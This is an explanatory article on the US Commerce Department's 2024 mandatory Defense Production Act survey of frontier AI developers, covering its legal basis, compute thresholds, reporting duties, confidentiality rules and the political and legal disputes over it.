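# The US Commerce Department's 2024 mandatory survey of frontier AI developers under the Defense Production Act

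## What the Commerce Department did in January 2024

On 26 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Three months earlier President Joe Biden had given the department until 28 January to require such companies to report on their models, the security around them and the results of their safety tests. BIS first stated plainly when it had issued the survey and that it was mandatory in September 2024, in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). Neither the questionnaire nor any company's answers appear to be public, so this account relies on Biden's order, a handful of official statements and the proposed rule.

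### The order, the law and the agency

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed federal agencies to address the risks and benefits of AI. *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024), a review by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counted 150 requirements in the order. Two of them concern the survey. Both are in section 4.2(a), and both gave the Secretary of Commerce, then Gina Raimondo, 90 days to act.

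Paragraph (i) covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" dual-use foundation models, the order's term for large general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk. Raimondo had to require these companies to report on their training activities and on who held the model weights (the numerical parameters a model learns in training) and how they protected them. The companies also had to report the results of red-team testing, meaning structured attempts to find flaws or dangerous abilities in a system. Paragraph (ii) covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large-scale computing cluster, a set of networked machines able to train such models. They had to report each cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Numerical thresholds limited both duties to very large models and clusters.

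Biden based this reporting on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry in support of the national defense. Congress passed it shortly after North Korea invaded South Korea. Schadlow's *Rebooting Defense Production Act* quotes President Harry Truman's explanation that manufacturers filling defense orders would get the steel, aluminum and copper they needed. The survey relied on section 705, which lets the government compel information from companies, including for studies of the industrial base, rather than on the law's powers over materials and production. A week after Biden signed the order, Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) remarked that a 73-year-old national security law would now bring disclosures from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

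BIS runs US export controls and also conducts industrial base surveys, which normally go to one industry and measure its ability to supply the national defense. It has the authority to do so because an earlier executive order delegated the president's DPA powers to the Commerce Department, which passed them on to BIS. According to the Federal Register notice, the Defense Department, the armed services, NASA and other agencies usually request these studies. Most of the questionnaires cover employment, supply chains, finances, production, and research and development, and some add a few questions to suit the industry. In the AI survey, BIS departed from this routine by asking companies whether their models had shown dangerous abilities in testing.

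### From October to January

On the day Biden signed the executive order, the Department of Commerce said that BIS "will invoke the Defense Production Act" to make developers report how they were testing their models and protecting them from theft. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said the bureau was ready "to develop the regulations and procedures mandated by today's executive order".

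Estevez's wording pointed toward formal rulemaking, but section 4.2(a) did not demand it. Biden told the Secretary to "require" developers to report, whereas in a nearby passage about cloud companies he told her to "propose regulations". A proposed regulation normally binds nobody until the agency has taken public comments and issued a final version, which is hard to do in 90 days. A survey under existing powers could bind its recipients at once. The 90-day deadline probably explains why BIS chose a survey, though the bureau gave no reason in its September proposal.

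Republicans in Congress objected before the survey went out. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reported on a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing on 13 December 2023. The committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, called the provision very broad and warned that it "moves us into a permission based approval process". She also said it was inconsistent for Biden to use the DPA here but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production. Saif Khan, a senior adviser at the Commerce Department, replied that officials did not see it as an approval process and that "it's really just an information gathering exercise". Senator Mike Rounds had told reporters the week before that members of his party had concerns about the DPA and would prefer legislation.

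Khan's answer is a useful early description of what the department thought it was doing, but it did not calm the opposition. On 26 January, the day BIS issued the survey, Politico reported that the technology lobby, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were attacking the use of emergency powers to collect information on advanced AI projects. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) reproduces the opening of that report, which described the reporting deadline as still a few days away.

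### Raimondo's remarks in Washington

The public first heard of the survey at a lunchtime event that same Friday. The Commerce Department, the Hoover Institution (a policy research center at Stanford) and Stanford's School of Engineering had arranged a 45-minute conversation at JP Morgan Chase in Washington to launch a review of emerging technologies. Hoover listed Raimondo as a speaker alongside Condoleezza Rice, its director, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and Miriam Vogel, who chaired the National AI Advisory Committee.

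Raimondo told the audience that her department was using the DPA "to do a survey". Companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model" and share "the results – the safety data – so we can review it". *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests* has the fullest version of the quotation, taken from Wired, and Stanford HAI's line-by-line tracker of the order includes the same words.

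She correctly called it a survey, but she was less precise about its scope. The order covered only models above a high threshold of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training), and it was not limited to language models. "Every time" also suggests a standing duty to notify the government of each training run, but nothing BIS has published shows that the January questionnaire created one. She gave no start date, and the department did not disclose which companies had to comply.

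Stanford HAI noted in the tracker that she also did not mention computing clusters. This seems to have been a matter of emphasis, since the White House mentioned clusters three days later, and in the autumn the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) listed them among what companies had reported.

### The separate measure on cloud customers

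Raimondo also announced a separate measure at the event, under a different law from the survey. Bloomberg Law's *US Wants Cloud Firms to Report Foreign Users Building AI* (2024) quoted her as saying that the department was "beginning the process of requiring US cloud companies to tell us" whenever a non-US entity used their machines to train a large language model. The measure's similarity to the survey has caused a good deal of confusion since.

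Developers reported on their own models under the survey, while the cloud measure would require companies that rent out computing power to report on foreign customers. Biden ordered the cloud measure in sections 4.2(c) and (d) of his executive order. In section 4.2(e), he authorized Raimondo to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives the president economic powers once he has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat. The relevant emergency, declared in April 2015, concerned malicious cyber activity. IEEPA also requires the president to report to Congress, which Biden did on the day he signed the order, in a letter to the Speaker printed in the White House's *House Document 118-75* (2023).

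BIS had already issued the survey when the Commerce Department published the cloud proposal on 29 January. The proposal was a draft for public comment, so it did not require cloud companies to report foreign customers.

Press accounts often confused the two measures. SiliconANGLE's *Biden Administration to implement new AI regulations on tech companies* (2024), published on 28 January, reported that "new rules" were coming for AI and cloud companies and presented the DPA reporting as the first of them. The confusion was partly understandable, because cloud companies could fall under both measures. Under section 4.2(a)(ii), a provider that owned a large enough cluster had to report it under the DPA, whoever its customers were. The DPA measure covers a company's own models and machines, while the other covers the activities of its foreign clients.

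### The White House statement and Buchanan's explanation

On Monday 29 January, Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, convened the White House AI Council, a group of senior officials from across the government, to review progress on the order. The administration declared that agencies had completed every action due within 90 days. The White House's fact sheet for the meeting, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), reported that officials had used DPA authorities "to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report vital information", and listed safety test results first. It said the companies "now must share" this information and must also report large computing clusters. It listed the cloud proposal separately, as a draft rule.

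This is the clearest official statement from January that the duty was already binding. The White House did not mention a survey, name a recipient or explain how companies were to comply. The Commerce Department repeated the same language on social media.

Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told the Associated Press that the government imposed the requirement because it wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", and that companies "need to meet that bar". *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) also reported that companies had committed to categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard, which somewhat weakens Buchanan's reason. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce agency, still had to write that standard, and the order gave it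 until late July.

Buchanan's explanation is hard to reconcile with Khan's in December, because a standard that companies must meet before release is close to the approval process that McMorris Rodgers feared and Khan denied. The text of the order supports Khan. Section 4.2(a) sets no standard that a model must pass and gives the government no power to block a release. Until NIST finished its guidance, companies only had to report the results of tests they had chosen to run. Buchanan was describing what the administration hoped companies would do. The reports could show officials that a developer had found a problem, but officials would have needed other authority or the developer's agreement to do anything further.

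Outside observers could confirm only part of the White House's claim. In February 2024 Stanford HAI examined 21 requirements that had fallen due by the 90-day mark. Its researchers verified 11 as fully implemented and eight as in progress, and found no conclusive evidence for the other two. They classed the DPA reporting as in progress because the Commerce Department had not disclosed details of its dealings with companies or what they had told it. They accepted that national security could justify withholding some of this information. By 31 May they had found no further conclusive evidence.

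### A rule, a survey and a pilot

Most early coverage described a future rule. The Wired report that other outlets drew on, *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government* (Knight, 2024), said the administration was "preparing" to use the DPA and that the rule "could take effect as soon as next week". GZERO Media's *Biden plays Big Brother for AI* also described Biden as "preparing to issue new rules". It said companies would have to disclose who owned their training data, but section 4.2(a) covers the ownership of model weights. The law firm Akin Gump's note *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) referred to both "new rules" and responses to a "DPA survey" in the same summary.

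The mistake is understandable, since none of these writers had an official notice to work from. It still matters to anyone relying on the January coverage, because BIS had not made a rule and developers were required to answer without one.

The correction came more than seven months later, in two sentences of a proposed rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published on 11 September 2024. BIS wrote that it had collected information under section 4.2(a) "via a mandatory survey" of companies developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models, and that the survey dated from 26 January. In a press release two days earlier, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), BIS had called the same survey "a pilot survey conducted by BIS earlier this year".

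The survey was "mandatory" because companies had to answer it, and a "pilot" because it was a trial for the quarterly reporting that BIS now proposed. The White House used the word "compel" in January, so the survey was not a voluntary experiment, though the press release alone might give that impression. It is less certain that BIS considered the survey a pilot when it sent out the questions, since the White House had presented the reporting in January as a completed task under the order.

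The September proposal also bears on Raimondo's phrase "every time". Biden had ordered reporting "on an ongoing basis". BIS proposed that companies that had answered the survey in full should report only additions, updates or changes since then. This suggests that the January questionnaire recorded each company's models and plans at a single point in time, and that BIS had no regular way to update that record. The instructions sent to the companies could show otherwise.

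## Who had to answer and what they had to report

### How BIS chose the recipients

A company had to answer the January 2024 survey only if BIS sent it one. Biden's order placed no duty directly on developers, even those that met all its conditions. BIS conducts industrial base surveys under 15 CFR part 702, which places the obligation on "every person who receives a survey".

BIS did not explain in its September 2024 Federal Register notice how it had identified companies as "developing or planning to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, or how many it had surveyed. SiliconANGLE, relying on Wired, named OpenAI, Google and Amazon Web Services as companies whose programs the new requirement would open to the government. This was a reporter's expectation two days after the survey went out, and no official list has confirmed it.

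When BIS issued part 702 in the Federal Register (2015), it said that it selects respondents by how likely they are to have relevant information, and that even a remote connection to the industry can be enough. Universities, nonprofits and government agencies can all receive a survey. BIS could have included chip suppliers or academic laboratories, but its description of the January recipients suggests that it surveyed a much smaller group.

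### Companies that owned only computing clusters

Section 4.2(a)(ii) of the order also covered companies that owned large computing clusters but built no models of their own, such as cloud providers that only rent out chips. It is less clear whether BIS surveyed them too.

The official statements suggest that only developers had to answer. In its fact sheet of 29 January, the White House said that the developers required to share their test results also had to report clusters. The September notice likewise names only developers as recipients of the survey. It states that the answers were responsive to all of section 4.2(a), including the paragraph on clusters, but BIS could have obtained that information by asking developers about their own clusters.

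In its March *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request* (2024), BIS asked Congress for $5.6 million and three new positions to carry out section 4.2. It wanted a team to check compliance and a secure way to collect company data repeatedly. The request describes the duty of cluster owners at length but does not mention whom BIS had already surveyed.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini gave a broader account in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, writing that the department had collected initial responses from "major AI developers and compute providers". The firm cited no source and may have meant companies such as Google and Microsoft, which are both. BIS most likely asked developers about their clusters and did not survey companies that had clusters but did not develop AI models. If so, the January answers gave officials an incomplete picture of where large-scale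 training could take place.

### The thresholds

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (without people labeling the examples), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it could. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

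Nobody can test a model for these abilities before it exists, so a duty that covered planned models needed a simpler trigger. In section 4.2(b) Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until she did so, the White House order applied these interim thresholds:

- For a model, training compute of more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (arithmetic on whole numbers or on numbers with a fractional part).
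- For a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, more than 10^23 operations.
- For a cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, with the machines in a single data center and connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second.

BIS was still using the two model thresholds in September, so the interim values almost certainly applied in January.

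### A worked example

Developers in early 2024 trained many of their largest models on Nvidia's H100 chip. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives the capacity of 16 H100s as 15,840 trillion operations per second for calculations with 16-bit numbers, or 9.9 × 10^14 per chip. At that rate, a capacity of 10^20 operations per second requires about 101,000 chips.

Other ways of counting give a much smaller number. An H100 can reach twice its normal theoretical rate by skipping multiplications by zero, a technique known as sparsity. It also works about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) uses a peak of 2,000 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers.

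| Counting method | Operations per second per H100 | H100s needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 9.9 × 10^14 | about 101,000 |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | 2.0 × 10^15 | about 50,500 |
| 8-bit, without sparsity | 2.0 × 10^15 | about 50,000 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 4.0 × 10^15 | about 25,000 |

Biden's order did not specify which number format to use or whether to include sparsity when counting operations. In January, the owner of 60,000 H100s in one data center could have argued that its cluster was too small to report, while BIS could have used the same data sheet to argue that it was large enough. In September, BIS proposed to count operations "without sparsity" and to treat a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, but it still did not choose a number format. Unless the January instructions were more precise, companies' answers may not have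 been comparable.

A cluster just large enough to report could train a model just large enough to report in about a month. Chips in a real training run fall well short of their theoretical maximum speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes 40% utilization when estimating the machines needed for the largest training runs. At that rate, a cluster at the threshold performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second and reaches the model threshold of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. At the 55% assumed in the study of Brazil and Mexico, it would take 21 days.

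Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, shows how high the model threshold was. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for every parameter and every token, a token being a word or piece of a word in the training data. About two of the six go into producing the model's prediction and four into working out how to correct it. Meta reported 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the calculation is:

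6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

One of the largest models with published figures that year thus used a little over a third of the compute that would have triggered reporting. Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 H100s, about a sixth of the cluster threshold at the 16-bit rate. Those chips could have performed 10^26 operations, the model threshold, in roughly six months at 40% utilization. A developer willing to train for that long could therefore have crossed the model threshold without owning a cluster that it had to report.

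### How many companies exceeded the thresholds

In February 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reported that no publicly known model met the general threshold of 10^26 operations. By July, no developer had officially reported such a model, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Both papers noted one model that appeared to exceed the lower biological threshold.

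BIS reached a similar conclusion in September. It estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It also said the minimum compute for reporting "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", citing an April 2024 survey of large models by the research group Epoch AI.

The estimate is sometimes useful as a rough guide to the size of the industry at this level, but it is not a count of the survey's recipients. It describes September rather than January, and it includes companies that qualified through their clusters. BIS could also have surveyed a company that exceeded neither threshold but planned to. The estimate's lower end of zero is still striking, because BIS had been able to study the survey answers for months. BIS may have been protecting confidential answers, or it may have taken a cautious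 range from public data.

The duty therefore applied largely to plans. The interim threshold covers any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, but section 4.2(a) also covers planned activities and companies that had only shown an intent to develop such models. Read literally, the threshold would have left developers with almost nothing to report in January. BIS evidently read the order more broadly, since it surveyed companies that were "planning to develop" such models. The order did not explain what counted as showing intent or how far ahead a company had to report its plans. In September BIS proposed a limit of six months.

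The order did not require companies to report on models below the threshold, despite Raimondo's "every time". A company could have trained and released an ordinary chatbot without coming near that threshold. BIS may have asked about smaller models anyway, or companies may have volunteered that information.

A biological model trained only on protein sequences may not meet a definition that requires broad data and many uses, even if its training used more than 10^23 operations. BIS wrote in September that it would deal with such models in "a separate survey", but did not say whether the January questionnaire had covered them.

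### What a recipient had to report

The order required developers to report on three subjects. One was their current and planned work on training, developing or producing dual-use foundation models. This included the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected training against "sophisticated threats", such as an intruder who tampers with the process.

Developers had to report separately who owned their model weights and who possessed them. The two can differ, for example when a developer stores its weights on a cloud provider's machines. Officials needed both answers to know where someone might steal a model.

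The remaining subject was red-team testing. Until NIST finished its guidance, a company had to include the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four kinds of danger:

- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
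- self-replication or propagation, meaning a model's ability to copy or spread itself.

The company also had to describe what it had done in response, such as changes that improved the model's results on the tests.

The order did not require companies to run tests or adopt particular security measures, but *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that the reporting duty strongly encouraged both, because a developer with nothing to report would look irresponsible to the regulator. That is plausible for a large company with a reputation to protect. But the duty could also discourage testing, since a company that never looks for a dangerous ability has no bad result to disclose, and the order did nothing to prevent this.

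The thresholds probably weakened the reporting of red-team results most, because those results exist only for models a company has already developed, and in January 2024 hardly any model was above 10^26 operations. Companies had more to report about their plans, security arrangements and computing clusters. Yet both Raimondo and the White House emphasized the safety test results.

BIS's September summary of section 4.2(a)(i) includes a fourth item that is not in the order's list, "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of these models or to risks that concern national security. BIS may have wanted room for follow-up questions, but it is unclear whether the January questionnaire contained a similar catch-all.

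The form of the questionnaire can only be inferred from other BIS surveys, which usually have a cover page explaining the legal duty to comply, then instructions, a glossary and questions designed for the industry. A company official certifies that the answers are complete and correct. Under Part 702, a company that supplies only a total when BIS asks for details has not complied, so a developer asked for the computing power of each cluster could not have given one figure for all its data centers.

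### Deadlines, exemptions and penalties

Each recipient of a BIS survey gets a letter with a deadline. A company can ask for more time, but extensions generally last no more than two weeks, and the original deadline stands until BIS agrees. BIS may excuse a company that has no physical presence in the United States, has no connection with the survey's subject, or has been in business for less than a year. It can also grant an exemption if answering would be impractical or take too much time.

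BIS tells survey recipients that their legal duty to answer overrides any confidentiality agreement with customers or other parties. This could have mattered to AI developers, whose contracts with cloud providers or outside testers may restrict what they can reveal.

If a company sends an incomplete answer, BIS can return it with a new deadline. If the company does not comply, BIS can issue a subpoena. The government can then ask a federal district court to order the company to obey, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act also makes willful failure to answer a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to one year in prison, or both.

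In 1992 Congress raised that fine from $1,000, but it is still trivial for a company that can pay for a cluster of 100,000 chips. Prison for an executive and a contempt order are more serious threats. BIS does not appear to have announced any subpoena or prosecution over the January survey.

The Paperwork Reduction Act gave recipients one procedural protection. The government cannot penalize anyone for ignoring a questionnaire covered by the law unless the questionnaire displays a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget. BIS planned to collect later AI reports under its existing approval for industrial base surveys, and it may have used the same approval in January.

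### Confidentiality

Companies' answers could reveal unreleased models, security weaknesses and the locations of valuable equipment. Section 705(d) prohibits the government from publishing or disclosing information if the president considers it confidential or the company requests confidential treatment. BIS automatically applies this protection to every survey response. An official who willfully breaks the rule faces the same maximum fine and prison term as a company that willfully refuses to answer.

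The government may disclose the information only if the president determines that withholding it would be "contrary to the interest of the national defense". In January 2024 Estevez, as under secretary, held the delegated power to make this determination. "Confidential" here does not mean classified, so the protection did not depend on the government's classification system.

Section 705(d) is less clear about sharing within the government. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph that restricted the disclosure of certain price-control records to other federal agencies, and removed it in 1992. The current text does not mention other agencies. Biden's order required companies to provide their information to "the Federal Government", which suggests that he expected officials outside BIS to use it.

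Confidentiality does not prevent the government from acting on an answer. BIS wrote in September that the information from AI developers would help officials determine which models were secure enough for products essential to national defense. A company that admitted to weak security might therefore have harmed its chances of supplying a model for those products. By contrast, BIS assured recipients of a different survey that their individual responses would not affect their eligibility for government funding.

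The confidentiality rule explains why the companies' answers are not public, but it less easily explains why the blank questionnaire isn't either, since the form contains no company information. BIS directs readers to a government website where they can look up earlier industrial base surveys and their background materials. The questions alone would show whether BIS asked about smaller models, biological models or companies that owned only clusters.

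## Whether the Defense Production Act allowed the survey

Section 705 of the DPA probably allowed BIS to send the January 2024 survey. Congress wrote the power in broad terms, and BIS had used it for decades to question other industries. Critics had a stronger case against some of the reasons officials gave, and against the permanent reporting that BIS proposed in September. No court appears to have ruled on the survey or the proposal.

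### How the power reached BIS

Section 705(a) entitles the president to obtain information and require reports from any person "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the DPA. Under the U.S. Code he may do this "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so he does not have to issue a new rule first. BIS bases its surveys on a clause in the same subsection that expressly covers industry studies.

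Biden's order cited the DPA but not section 705. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, identified the section because the order's demand for "information, reports, or records" echoes its wording. Thea D. Rozman-Kendler, an assistant secretary at BIS, had already confirmed this to Congress in May, when she listed the AI survey among the bureau's section 705 work, alongside studies of the civil space industry, public health suppliers and Chinese-made chips (*Statement of Thea D. Rozman-Kendler*, 2024).

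She also described it as a survey of AI developers and "computing cluster providers". That makes it somewhat more likely that BIS surveyed companies that owned clusters but built no models, although later in the same testimony she mentioned only developers.

BIS's survey power comes from a delegation in President Barack Obama's Executive Order 13603 of March 2012. That order and BIS's general survey rules, 15 CFR part 702, predated Biden's AI order, so BIS needed no new regulation in January.

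Compliance with the Paperwork Reduction Act is harder to check. In the September Federal Register notice, BIS gave the control number of its standing approval for industrial base surveys, 0694-0119, but did not say whether the January questionnaire had included it. A missing number would have protected recipients from penalties for not responding, but it would not have removed BIS's authority to request the information.

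### The limits in section 705

Congress requires a "competent authority" to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins. The government must also be sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data. A BIS clearance file on OMB.report reproduces this wording.

BIS could easily meet the condition on existing data. It had last assessed the AI industry in 1994. Leading developers had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would share some safety information. But *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) points out that a voluntary promise lets each company choose what to share and when.

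It is more debatable whether the survey met the requirement of a defined purpose. Biden set the scope in section 4.2(a) of his executive order, and gave the purpose as ensuring "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for the national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. Khan and Buchanan then explained the collection in conflicting ways, and Rozman-Kendler gave Congress a further purpose, helping the government develop safety standards. If a company had sued, BIS would have had to show that somebody had defined a purpose the DPA allows before it sent the questions, and the order was probably enough to show that.

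### Section 705 and Title I

Much of the criticism treated the survey as if BIS had used Title I, the best-known part of the DPA. Title I lets the government make a company accept an order and fill it before other customers' orders. Rozman-Kendler estimates that the Defense Department places about 300,000 such orders a year. The government also used this power to obtain ventilators and masks during the COVID-19 pandemic.

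Bullock and colleagues described how a president could, in theory, turn Title I into a licensing system for AI by allocating scarce chips only to companies that met government conditions, or by ordering other companies to put different work ahead of building dangerous models. They called this unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. The survey gave BIS no such control over what companies made or whom they served. In 2026, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly threatened to use the law to make the developer Anthropic remove guardrails from its models, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*.

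The two powers were mixed up at a House Oversight subcommittee hearing on 21 March 2024, led by Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican. Representative Tim Burchett asked what goods the order directed companies to produce. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, answered, "Documents containing highly sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information" (House Oversight Committee, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024).

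Section 705 of the DPA exists to obtain documents. At the hearing, Burchett asked whether the government had ever used the DPA to extract information. Chilson and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said they knew of no earlier case. But Rozman-Kendler testified seven weeks later that the Commerce Department had conducted more than 60 industrial base assessments and 150 surveys over 38 years. In his written testimony for the hearing, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson 2024), Chilson had himself called such assessments the most common use of section 705.

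### The government's defense argument

BIS gave its fullest justification in the September proposal, starting with products that the armed forces already buy. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers use AI to improve accuracy and maneuverability, satellite and radar manufacturers use it to filter out noise, and cybersecurity firms use it to respond to attacks faster. BIS expected dual-use foundation models to improve all of these products, and noted that other countries were trying to build such models into their own defenses.

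Defense manufacturers would therefore need access to the models. BIS argued that the government had to know how many American companies were developing them, or had the hardware to do so, before it could decide whether to stimulate more development. BIS said the government also needed to know how developers had tested and protected their models, because an unreliable model in a weapon could injure or kill people, and an enemy could disable or manipulate a model the military depended on.

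This part of the argument is strong because BIS has long asked other suppliers similar questions. Bullock and colleagues cite BIS's 2018 study of the supply chain for the Air Force's C-17 transport aircraft, which has more than ten pages on suppliers' physical and cyber security.

The questions about dangerous abilities are harder to defend as a study of the industrial base. Officials learn little about whether American industry can supply the armed forces by asking whether a model can help a terrorist make a biological weapon. BIS replied that the government had to prepare defense manufacturers for enemies who might use such models, and that test results would show whether the government should invest in countermeasures. That policy is sensible, but the same reasoning would cover almost any product an enemy could misuse. When Mace asked whether a future government could demand secret plans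 from firms in any emerging technology, Chilson answered that Biden's order contained "no limiting principle".

### Whether AI safety is "national defense"

In 1950 Congress defined national defense mainly in terms of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other departments concerned with defense (Congressional Research Service, 2025). It later added energy production, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Today the term also covers homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity".

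In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) argues that even this definition is too narrow to cover Biden's order. The president may collect information only to administer the DPA, which she reads as a law about securing critical goods. She objects that Biden relied on worries about bias, fraud and lost jobs, none of which has a clear connection to defense, and adds that AI is not in short supply.

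Mehra is right that algorithmic bias would be a poor reason for a DPA survey, but Biden raised worries about bias in the order's general statements of purpose. In section 4.2, where he required the reporting, he cited national defense and critical infrastructure. The four kinds of red-team results he asked for included results on biological weapons and software vulnerabilities, both of which fit easily within homeland security.

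Chilson also told the subcommittee that the United States led the world in AI and faced no threat of a shortage. But Congress did not make a shortage a condition for a study, and officials often use these surveys to find out whether one exists. BIS has studied quality as well as quantity. Its 2010 assessment of counterfeit electronics, published after fake parts had caused failures in military systems, examined how companies and agencies tested what they bought. Bullock and colleagues similarly argue that safety testing is as much a part of making a sophisticated product as injection molding.

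### Whether the DPA required an emergency

Mace told the March hearing that "we are not at war today" and that, if AI was an emergency, it was not a temporary one. In written testimony, Chilson likewise called the DPA an emergency power and complained that Biden had never identified the emergency or said when it would end.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, raised the same objection with Raimondo in the last week of June, at a House hearing on her department's budget. He said that the DPA was meant for securing munitions in wartime, that the country had not declared war, and that the companies had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), she answered, "Yes, it's not tanks and missiles", and added that defense in the modern world also meant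 AI, semiconductors, data centers, satellites and drones. The foundation, which opposed the reporting, transcribed only part of her reply. It also says she suggested that her department was using the DPA because Congress had not given it newer tools.

Raimondo's examples answered Obernolte's point about the supply chain. A better reply to his point about war is that Section 705 does not require a war or emergency. Congress wrote in the DPA's statement of policy, which Mehra quotes, that the law should help meet defense needs "during peacetime" as well as in national emergencies. At a House hearing in May, Cynthia Spishak of the Federal Emergency Management Agency had said that officials could use the DPA outside emergencies, according to *House Committee on Financial Services* (2024), a summary by the trade association SIFMA.

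When President George H. W. Bush signed amendments to the DPA in 1992, he said that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. Bullock and colleagues treat his remark as a sign that Biden's use of the section was unusually aggressive, though the remark has no legal force. It also suggests that Bush thought the law permitted such surveys, since he would otherwise have had little reason to worry about them.

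Congress had set the parts of the DPA that BIS relied on to expire on 30 September 2025 unless it renewed them, contrary to Mace's further warning that the new powers had "no logical sunset".

### Whether the survey was regulation in disguise

On 2 February 2024, a week after BIS issued the survey, the attorneys general of 20 states, led by Utah's Sean Reyes, sent Raimondo a letter objecting to the order. They wrote that the order was "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything", and that it would centralize government control over a technology developed by private companies. They also complained that the process was opaque. Thierer read from the letter at the March hearing.

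Their complaint about secrecy was fair, but their description of the duty was less accurate. In a passage that Chilson quotes, they said companies would have to "conduct various tests based on federal regulations". Biden had ordered companies to report test results, not to run tests. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar mistake when she told the subcommittee that developers would have to submit to "government-run red teaming".

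Mehra makes a subtler version of the objection, that officials collected the answers in order to regulate later. Rozman-Kendler's testimony gives this some support. She told Congress that the survey would help the government develop "guardrails and common-sense standards" for AI developers. But she was describing standards that companies could adopt, and she said they would encourage the use of AI in critical infrastructure and defense.

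Earlier surveys had also led to rules. After the counterfeit electronics study, the Senate held hearings, Congress changed the law on how the government buys and tests electronics, and BIS helped revise the defense purchasing regulations. The original survey was still not a regulation itself. The AI survey would have amounted to regulation if BIS had used it to make companies run particular tests or delay a release, but there is no public evidence that it did.

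### Whether Congress had to decide

Chilson objected on constitutional grounds. He argued that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress, that Congress was considering many AI bills, and that a president could not act before Congress did by referring generally to the DPA. This objection does not depend on the details of the survey.

Congress had already acted when it passed section 705, and that is a better defense of the order than its supporters gave at the March hearing. Representative Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said Congress was failing to do its job and the president had an obligation to act. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, said Biden had invoked the DPA in the absence of congressional action. Neither point supplies legal authority because, as the South Carolina Republican William Timmons replied, slowness in Congress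 does not entitle a president to legislate.

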